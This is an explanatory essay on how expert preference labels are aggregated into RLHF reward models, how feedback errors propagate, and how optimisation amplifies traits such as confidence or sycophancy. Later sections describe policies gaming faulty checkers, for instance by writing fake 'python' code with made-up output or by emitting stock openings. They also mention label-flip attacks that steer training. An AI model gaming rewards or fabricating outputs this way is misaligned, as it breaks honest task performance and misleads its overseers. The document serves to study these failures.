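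The choice of pairs can matter even more when majority preferences form a cycle. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider three equal groups of raters who rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model trained only on the first two comparisons ranks A highest, while one trained only on the last two ranks B highest. No set of scores can represent all three majority preferences, and fitting the model does not reveal this.

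Near-duplicates, which voting theorists call *clones*, have a similar effect. Suppose the policy samples 20 replies to the lonely person, and ten amount to A, nine to B and one to C. C's share is 5%, and A leads. Adding two paraphrases of the C reply raises C's share to 3 in 22, or about 14%, and B leads. Language models produce clones all the time, because they tend to write the same few answers in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of variants often reflects how a developer sampled and filtered the answers as much as what anyone prefers.

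Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to clones, which are near-copies of a response, and demonstrated it on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest on average.

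Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Clones then share one answer's weight, and in the Paris test the scores for the three topics barely moved. But somebody has to decide what counts as close, and stable scores don't establish which answer should win. For the psychiatrists, B would still beat A if replies like C filled more than a tenth of the space. Procaccia and colleagues add that they built the Paris case to show the problem, and that it isn't evidence of how common clones are in practice.

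### What majority labels change

Many developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's pick, which changes the voting rule. Fitting scores to majority labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is called the *Copeland rule*. Among the psychiatrists' three replies, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first and stays first no matter how many paraphrases of C the policy writes.

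Labeling each pair by majority vote removes the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. A 55 to 45 vote for A produces the same label as a 100 to 0 vote. The logistic loss on that label keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, so the gap grows until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores limits it. When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, majority rule often ends in a tie, as *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out.

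A majority label also depends on whom the developer asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert raters with crowd workers on MultiPref, a public dataset of paired answers. In about one in eleven comparisons, the expert majority and the crowd majority picked opposite winners. These reversals cancelled out in the average results, so both groups ranked six language models in the same order. A reward model, however, trains on the individual comparisons, where the reversals remain. *Hidden Consensus* also cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

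Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF already behaves much like the Copeland rule. Raters are expensive, so most comparisons have only one, which makes each pair's label all-or-nothing. They prove that a reward model fitted to these labels gives the top score to any answer that beats all the others in the data. They suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite breaking many of the rules that voting theorists consider basic.

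The result is correct, but it concerns the reply that wins in the collected labels, which may not be the one most experts would choose. Suppose a different psychiatrist, picked at random from the 100, judges each of the three pairs. B then wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. In a large dataset, the reward model is also trained on thousands of single comparisons between replies that resemble A and replies that resemble B. It can't score each reply separately, so it averages over similar ones, which should bring it back towards the Borda ranking. The Paris test is consistent with this, since the clones changed the top topic even though each description appeared in only one comparison.

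### Is Borda a good rule for experts?

The main argument for Borda is that it favours answers most people can accept. None of the 100 psychiatrists ranks B last, but 45 rank A last. If those 45 think a reply without a disclaimer could harm someone, and the other 55 merely find one extra sentence clumsy, B is surely the better reply to train on.

But comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant loses 80% of users one point of value each and gains the other 20% ten points each. Mentioning it then gains users 1.2 points on average, even though 80% of them prefer an answer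 without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average value from comparisons alone. They also warn that a system that gives full weight to strong feelings caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Two results differ on how much average value this loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the compared answers have the same distribution as the base policy's output. The loss is moderate unless the two distributions are very different. Halpern and colleagues report a worse result for training without the KL penalty. When raters respond sharply to small differences in value, the ratio of the best achievable average value to the Borda winner's can be at least twice the ratio under the best rule for the same data. This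 is a worst case, and which of the two results describes a real panel of experts depends on where its comparisons came from.

Critics of Borda also object that it rewards blandness. Suppose the 45 psychiatrists have their own favourite, reply D, and there is also a poor reply, E. Now 55 experts rank the replies A, B, D, E, and 45 rank them D, B, E, A. Against a random other reply, B scores 0.67, D 0.63 and A 0.55, so B gets the highest reward although it is nobody's first choice. This may be a reasonable compromise in a reply to a lonely person, but in a differential diagnosis it could be a list so vague that no specialist objects to it, though none would have written it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda also gives experts a reason to misreport their rankings.

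These arguments assume that the reward model can set each score freely. In practice, it computes every score from the same parameters, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* warns that well-known voting results don't apply directly because the settings differ. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, such as its length and tone. Such a model can rank C above B even when every rater prefers B to C, because other comparisons pull the shared weights the other way. If the model could set each score freely, it would always rank B above C, because B's Borda score would be higher.

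### Contested pairs look like settled ones

A developer could tolerate an imperfect voting rule if the reward model gave two responses similar scores whenever experts disagreed about which was better. The policy would then gain little reward by favoring either one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models do this.

The researchers used MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Excluding pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of these contested pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests accounted for 20% and 22%,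 and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or interpretation, and relatively little from one rater missing a mistake that another caught.

Next they trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They measured how well a small gap in scores identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, using the AUC, where 0.5 is a coin toss:

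| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork 27B (public model) | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron 70B (public model) | 0.400 | – |

All of them did slightly worse than chance, so the gaps were on the whole no narrower on contested pairs than on agreed ones. This is expected with majority labels, which hide the disagreement, but more surprising with every rater's label. Training on all the labels made the MultiPref model less confident in general, but no better at identifying contested pairs. Even on pairs where the raters agreed, the average probability it gave to its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67%.

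The Borda theorem explains part of this. A single score has to reflect how an answer fares against all the others, so the vote it predicts between two answers can be far from the real one. In the psychiatrists' example, the predicted share for B is 63%, but the true share is 45%. The other part is that a reward model must predict from the text alone which answers will divide people, which Borgohain and Mariathas's classifiers could barely do for physicians. Some prediction is possible, though. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of scores for each answer reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

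Zhang and colleagues studied general requests to chatbots, and most of the causes of disagreement they found concern style. Disagreement among experts about treatment might be easier or harder to detect from the text. Independent replications of the test are hard to find. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses both datasets and two others, and trains on the share of raters who preferred each answer rather than the majority's choice. But it discards every pair on which the raters split evenly, and in one of the added datasets the "raters" are ten reward models.

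If the finding holds for experts, a policy can earn about as much reward for siding with one camp on a contested question as for giving an answer that every expert prefers. If the policy then sided with the 55 psychiatrists who don't want a disclaimer, the objections of the 45 who do would have no effect on the finished model, and vice versa.

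## Which errors in feedback average out and which can be exploited

Collecting more labels averages out some errors in expert feedback but not others. Training can even make an error more common, because a policy may learn to write the kind of response that causes it. The share of wrong labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do. It matters more whether the errors are random, depend on the expert, or depend on some feature of the response.

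### Slips that affect every comparison equally

Suppose that each recorded choice has the same chance ε of being wrong, whoever makes it and whatever the answers contain. If a share P of experts prefers answer y to answer z, then y wins a recorded comparison when an expert who prefers y records that choice correctly, or when an expert who prefers z slips:

P_recorded = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

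For any ε below one half, a higher P still gives a higher P_recorded. A Borda score is an average of such shares, so the same formula applies and the ranking stays the same. If the psychiatrists who compared replies to a lonely person err 20% of the time, the score of the reply with a short disclaimer falls from 0.725 to 0.635, and the score of the reply without one falls from 0.55 to 0.53.

The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.175 to 0.105, which is 60% of its old size, so the developer needs more comparisons to detect it. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. That means about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1 / 0.6²), and slightly more in practice because votes near 50% vary more.

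Slips also narrow the gaps between rewards. If 75% of physicians prefer the answer about blood pressure tablets, a slip rate of 20% lowers the recorded share to 65% and reduces the fitted reward gap from 1.10 points to 0.62. With β at 3, the trained policy writes that answer 86% of the time instead of 96%. Raising β to about 5.3 would restore the 96% rate, so in this simple case random error has the same effect as weaker optimisation pressure.

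Experiments on real preference data are consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the labels in HelpSteer2 before training a reward model on them. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test of picking the better answer, close to its score with clean labels. With all the labels random, it scored 0.532, where guessing gives 0.5. Shifting the ratings systematically, as a strict rater might, also made little difference.

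### When the careless experts share an opinion

The result changes if some experts slip more often than others and also hold different views. Say that 60% of experts prefer A but make mistakes 40% of the time, perhaps because they rate at the end of a long shift, while the 40% who prefer B make mistakes only 5% of the time. A then wins

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

or 38% of the comparisons. B wins clearly although most experts prefer A, and more comparisons from the same people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

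In general, A wins most of the recorded comparisons only if

p_A (1 − 2ε_A) > p_B (1 − 2ε_B)

where p_A and p_B are the sizes of the two camps and ε_A and ε_B their error rates. Each camp counts for its size times its reliability, here 0.12 for A's supporters and 0.36 for B's. Carelessness does no harm to the ranking if it is equally common in both camps. But a close vote needs only a small difference in care: in the panel that split 55 to 45 over disclaimers, the majority loses once it errs more than about 13% of the time against the minority's 5%.

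A statistician would recommend giving careful experts more weight if the question has a correct answer. But if the two camps apply different standards, this weighting discounts one standard because the people who hold it were tired.

Error rates can also depend on the pair. Suppose the psychiatrists make errors only when comparing the reply with the short disclaimer to the one with the long disclaimer, which they skim and judge wrongly 40% of the time. The short disclaimer's win rate in that comparison falls from 100% to 60%, its Borda score drops from 0.725 to 0.525, and the reply without a disclaimer now has the highest score, 0.55. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) bases a training method on an error rate that depends on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other.

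It is hard to say how common such errors are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, as probably noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more of the noise. These flags can't separate mistakes from considered minority views, so 39% is better read as an estimate of the share of surprising labels. Many experiments avoid the problem by swapping labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but uniform swaps represent only the noisy ones. It can matter a great deal which labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a policy towards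 a chosen target by flipping a small, carefully selected set of pairs.

### Approving and rejecting single responses

Experts often judge one response at a time, as the HealthBench physicians did. Two numbers then describe their errors. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good responses that they approve, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad responses that they approve. If a share q of the policy's responses is good and each approval earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

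q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + Jq, where J = TPR − FPR

A good response scores J(1 − q) above this average, and a bad one scores Jq below it. Many training algorithms use these differences. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, the policy generates several responses to the same question, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. The sign of J therefore determines the direction of learning, and its size determines the strength of the signal.

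An expert who approves 90% of sound treatment plans and 30% of unsound ones has a J of 0.6. An expert who approves 95% of all plans, sound or unsound, has a J of zero, even though they rarely reject a sound one. If both kinds of mistake have the same rate ε, then J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrinks the gaps between comparisons.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how training proceeds under GRPO. With p for the share of wrong responses, η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplest equation is

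dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero (*learning*). When J is zero, it doesn't change systematically (*drift*). When J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate the policy's output (*collapse*). Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. A program tested each solution and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems in a separate validation set.

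| J | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The last row shows that the boundary is sharp, since verdicts only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve these problems.

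Rad and colleagues claim that noise changes the rate of learning but not the final accuracy. According to their equation, any positive J leads to the same accuracy, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed to reach it. Their experiments are consistent with the claim but can't confirm it, because they stopped after 1,410 steps with clear differences between the rows. They also switched off the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its base model.

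With the penalty on, noise also changes the end point of training. J is the gap in average reward between good and bad responses, so the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of a good response by exp(βJ). If half of the base policy's responses are good and β is 3, the trained policy produces good responses 95% of the time when J is 1, 86% when J is 0.6 and 71% when J is 0.3. More training doesn't raise these figures. Rad and colleagues also find that GRPO with a penalty reaches a stable mixture of good and bad responses that depends on J.

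The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because false approvals do more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster progress in the row where the checker never rejects a right solution, and that row did worse. Their main equation explains the difference better. If a model solves 13% of problems, a checker that rejects 70% of right solutions rewards about 4% of attempts, while one that approves 70% of wrong solutions rewards about 74% of attempts. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is less than half as large in the first case, so each reward has more effect.

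### How much random error training can take

Most of the evidence on noisy rewards comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the reward on randomly chosen questions, so that the model was rewarded for wrong answers instead of right ones. With 40% of the questions reversed, accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed only when half of the questions were reversed, which left no signal.

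Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did far worse, and its accuracy fell to zero with 30% of the questions reversed. J was then 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. A positive J evidently does not guarantee learning in practice, and tolerance for noise depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand.

A second experiment by Lv and colleagues helps explain Qwen's tolerance of noise. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. It fell as training went on, as the model kept returning to its earlier steps, even after reaching the right answer, until it had no space left to state an answer. The peak suggests that Qwen had learned the mathematics earlier and that almost any reward for careful-looking work brought it out. Qwen's tolerance is therefore weaker evidence that noise in expert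 feedback would do little harm, because expert feedback should teach standards that the model does not already follow.

The effect of wrong answer keys also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of them did little harm in most settings, but Llama fitted the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong key can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. If it never does, no attempt earns a reward and the policy learns nothing from the question. Such keys still lower accuracy. In tests with 800 problems, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 44.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong answers the policy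 never gave, and 36.1% when half of them were.

The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread across the responses to one question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises with eight attempts at each. Reversing the results for all eight attempts together 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Reversing a whole group's results exactly reverses the update from that group, so when a fraction ε of groups is reversed, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one.

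Reversing the feedback on single attempts did more harm than reversing it for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 for single attempts and to 0.891 for whole groups. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing the feedback on all of them leaves them equal, and nothing changes. Reversing it for one makes that program look like the only failure, so training pushes hard against a correct program. Lv and colleagues had assumed that errors on single responses would hardly matter. The question is still open because Plesner and colleagues had only one or two runs for most of these comparisons.

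### Errors that a policy can trigger

So far, the policy's output could not change how often an error occurred. An *exploitable error* is a systematic error in the policy's favour that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The table gives the models' accuracy on new sums, as measured by a perfect checker. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

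| Error in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
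| Accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points, while accepting every response that contained one particular word reduced it to almost zero. Rejecting correct answers that used a common format did little harm, because the models could learn to avoid that format.

"python" did much more damage than "Certainly" because it changed how the models solved the problem. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code, did not run it, and made up its output. In both cases nearly every response eventually earned the reward, so the responses in a group had equal rewards and nothing pushed the model towards correct arithmetic any more. By then, the "python" runs had already lost a working method.

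The equation from Rad and colleagues does not predict this collapse. The checker accepted every right answer, so J could not fall below zero. The equation also assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass, but here the chance depended on how the model wrote them. At the start, ordinary working earned the reward about 20% of the time and imitation code earned it every time, so training made the imitation more common, although it almost never gave the right sum.

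Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They take the responses that contain it, ask how much better or worse than their group each one is by the true standard, and average. They then trained OLMo on 51 short phrases, one phrase per run:

- "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the base model's responses, mostly in good ones (conditional advantage 0.27). Rewarding it produced a plateau at 68% accuracy.
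- "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but went with bad responses (−0.13). The model ended up repeating its instructions, and accuracy fell to 2%.
- "Let me verify" also went with bad responses (−0.14) but was rarer, at 5.9%. Correct working won before the phrase could spread, and accuracy reached 89%.

The trigger's reliability is just as important. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was almost normal. A likely explanation is that a trigger that works half the time earns less than ordinary attempts once those succeed more than half the time, and Qwen's can eventually succeed about 85% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, instead attributes the result to a low conditional advantage.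 That is less likely because the conditional advantage depends only on true quality, so it is the same whether the trigger works always or half the time.

### Why the error rate is a poor warning

A developer who measured the "python" checker before training would have found it nearly perfect, because the base models rarely used the word. Egashira and colleagues give other examples in which the error rate understated or overstated the harm. They halved the tolerance of the checker that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the errors consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at the start meant nearly every right answer. Training was slow but recovered.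 Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector failed to recognise as English.

An error that severely harms one model can leave another unaffected. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" in training, so the faulty checker had no effect on it. Some patterns are also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any response within a certain length range, most of the models had trouble hitting that range unless it was close to their usual length.

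Some of these results suggest that a little careful checking can help a lot. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step. This repaired most of the damage from the trigger word "Certainly", but "python" still caused a collapse unless they used the perfect checker on every second step. In both cases, the trigger words usually stayed in the responses, alongside correct working.

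### Errors that nobody planted

All of these errors were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained the same small model twice on 250 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with about 105 tests per task.

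The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75. The gap was small even though the weak tests missed real bugs. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and confirmed real bugs in 48% of them.

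The policy did not learn to exploit these errors, even though they were persistent and in its favour. They were about as common in the first steps of training as in the last, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. A hole in one task's tests rewards one particular bug in that task and does not help the policy on other tasks, whereas "python" worked on every question. Two other small models gave similar results. But 400 steps is a short run, and a stronger model might find a pattern that these models did not.

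Weaknesses in feedback seem much more dangerous when they are the same on every question, even if nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe training with a language model judge that tended to approve stock openings. In the end, 94% of the responses were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### From checkers to experts

Experts often have no right answer to compare a response with, unlike checkers for sums and code. The closest test of human feedback is another experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained reward models on human comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer3 and then trained a policy with each. In direct comparisons, the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but 25% over the one trained with a 65% accurate model. Some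 tolerance for errors in the reward model therefore carries over to human preferences. But training lasted just 200 steps, which gave the policies little time to find weaknesses in the reward models. The 65% accurate model also gave most responses nearly the same score, so its errors may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

The results on random error should generalise best across domains, because a misclick is the same mistake in a medical panel as in a maths dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists annotator drift, a gradual change in how raters label. Drift can distort a dataset, but a policy can't trigger it.

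J carries over less easily because it requires a standard of what counts as good. Psychiatrist A's lenient approvals on boundaries hardly depended on C's rule about disclaimers, so they have a J of about zero by C's standard, though they may be excellent by A's own. A developer who reports a single error rate for such a panel has therefore chosen one standard over another.

J can also fall without any gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite a model used as a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Experts could also miss more errors when judging a stronger model. Adding more judges may not help much, because they can all miss the same errors. Another study in the survey found that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

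Inconsistent errors by experts can still be exploited in RLHF, even though neither model exploited a trigger that worked half the time. The policy is trained on scores from a reward model, which can turn an occasional error into a consistent one. If experts choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add about 0.4 points for length, and it adds them to every long answer. The policy can collect those points without giving up correct content, so length doesn't compete with quality the way "python" did.

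## How optimisation magnifies a small tilt in the labels

The effect of a seemingly small 0.4-point bonus for length depends on the optimisation pressure β and on how often the base policy already writes long answers. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that raters slightly prefer, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user.

### From 62% of experts to 93% of answers

Suppose two answers to a medical question have the same content, but one sounds confident and the other hedges. Experts pick the confident one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 points. Suppose also that nothing else about the answers affects the reward.

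The optimal policy reweights answers by exp(β × reward), so training multiplies the odds of a confident answer (the ratio of confident to hedged answers) by exp(0.49β). If 20% of the base policy's answers are confident, the odds start at 0.25.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers, starting from 20% | Confident answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 64% | 7% |
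| 8 | 50 | 93% | 34% |

At β = 8, patients would see a hedged answer 7% of the time, although the experts chose one 38% of the time. No expert made a mistake, and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

The KL penalty does not prevent this, because making an already common trait more common adds little to the penalty. Raising the trait's frequency from 20% to 93% adds about 1.24 to the KL divergence. At β = 8, the objective divides that by eight, so the penalty is 0.16 points, while the average reward rises by 0.36.

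Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same point with raters who split 51 to 49. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. With the penalty, it reproduces the raters' split in general only if β is 1 and the base policy writes both answers equally often. Real base policies are much less even. When the researchers drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer responses are so much less probable. Replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for a smaller model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected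 reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

### When training raises a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let g(x, y) measure how strongly answer y to question x shows some trait. It could be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. Since the optimal policy reweights the base policy's answers by exp(βr), the average of g after training is

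E_new[g] = E_base[ g × exp(βr) ] / Z, where Z = E_base[ exp(βr) ]

E_base is an average over the base policy's answers to the question, and E_new is the same for the trained policy. Subtracting the base policy's average of g gives

E_new[g] − E_base[g] = ( E_base[ g × exp(βr) ] − E_base[g] × E_base[ exp(βr) ] ) / Z

The expression in the large brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

E_new[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base( g, exp(βr) ) / Z

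Because Z is always positive, training increases a trait exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the base policy's answers.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's share under the base policy, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average over answers without it. In the example, with β at 4 and the reward of hedged answers set to 0, m₁ is 7.09, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.22. The change is 0.16 × 6.09 / 2.22, or 0.44, which takes the share from 20% to 64%.

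When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the rule simplifies to

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

This predicts 28% at β = 1, close to the exact 29%, but 83% instead of 93% at β = 8.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that training has almost no effect on a trait that the base policy hardly ever shows. This holds at low optimisation pressure, but at higher pressure rarity limits the effect less, as the last column of the table shows, because training multiplies the odds of rare and common traits by the same factor.

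The theorem requires only that the trait correlates with the reward, whether or not raters care about the trait. If the base policy's confident answers tend to be more accurate, rewarding accuracy will make the policy sound more confident, even if every rater ignores tone. A rise in a trait therefore doesn't prove that the labels are biased.

A trait can win most votes and still have a lower mean reward. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds of the trait winning, taken over pairs in which only one answer has the trait. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of confident answers beat hedged ones 62% of the time, while the other 10% contain a dangerous error and win only once in a thousand comparisons. Experts still pick the confident answer in 56% of comparisons, but its mean reward is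 0.25 points lower.

Even so, confidence declines in this case only if β is below about 0.13. At higher values, training mostly removes the dangerous answers and makes the other confident ones more common. Optimisation must be weak for a trait's average reward to reliably predict whether training will make the trait more common.

### Rare answers with very high scores

As β grows, exp(βr) depends more and more on the highest scores. In the earlier case, every confident answer scored 0.49 and every hedged answer scored 0. If 1% of the hedged answers are instead outstanding and score 3, confident answers are still ahead by 0.46 points on average. Their share of the policy's answers rises from 20% to 26% at β = 1, then drops to 12% at β = 2 and 0.1% at β = 4, where the policy writes the outstanding hedged answers almost every time.

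This reversal is desirable if those answers deserve their scores, but harmful if the reward model scored them highly by mistake. A trait that scores badly on average may become less common in a short, cautious training run but dominate in a longer one, because the longer run shifts the policy towards the few versions of the trait that the reward model overrates.

### Picking the best of N

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means more optimisation pressure.

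Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. The chance that N − 1 other answers all score below y is U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N answers could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of y by N × U(y)^(N−1), assuming no ties for first place. The same subtraction as before gives Shapira and colleagues' theorem for best-of-N:

E_best-of-N[g] − E_base[g] = N × Cov_base( g, U^(N−1) )

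If only tone affects the reward, the system returns a confident answer whenever at least one of the N answers is confident. If 20% of answers are confident before selection, this happens 59% of the time with four answers, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. These figures would be the same if the labels favoured confidence by only 51 to 49, because selection uses only the order of the scores. In practice, other qualities also affect the score, so the share of confident answers rises more slowly with N and depends on how strongly the labels favour confidence.

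### Overoptimisation

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model matches the raters perfectly. A real reward model makes errors, and strong optimisation exploits them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

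The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. This is *overoptimisation*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b the later losses. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted only as early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

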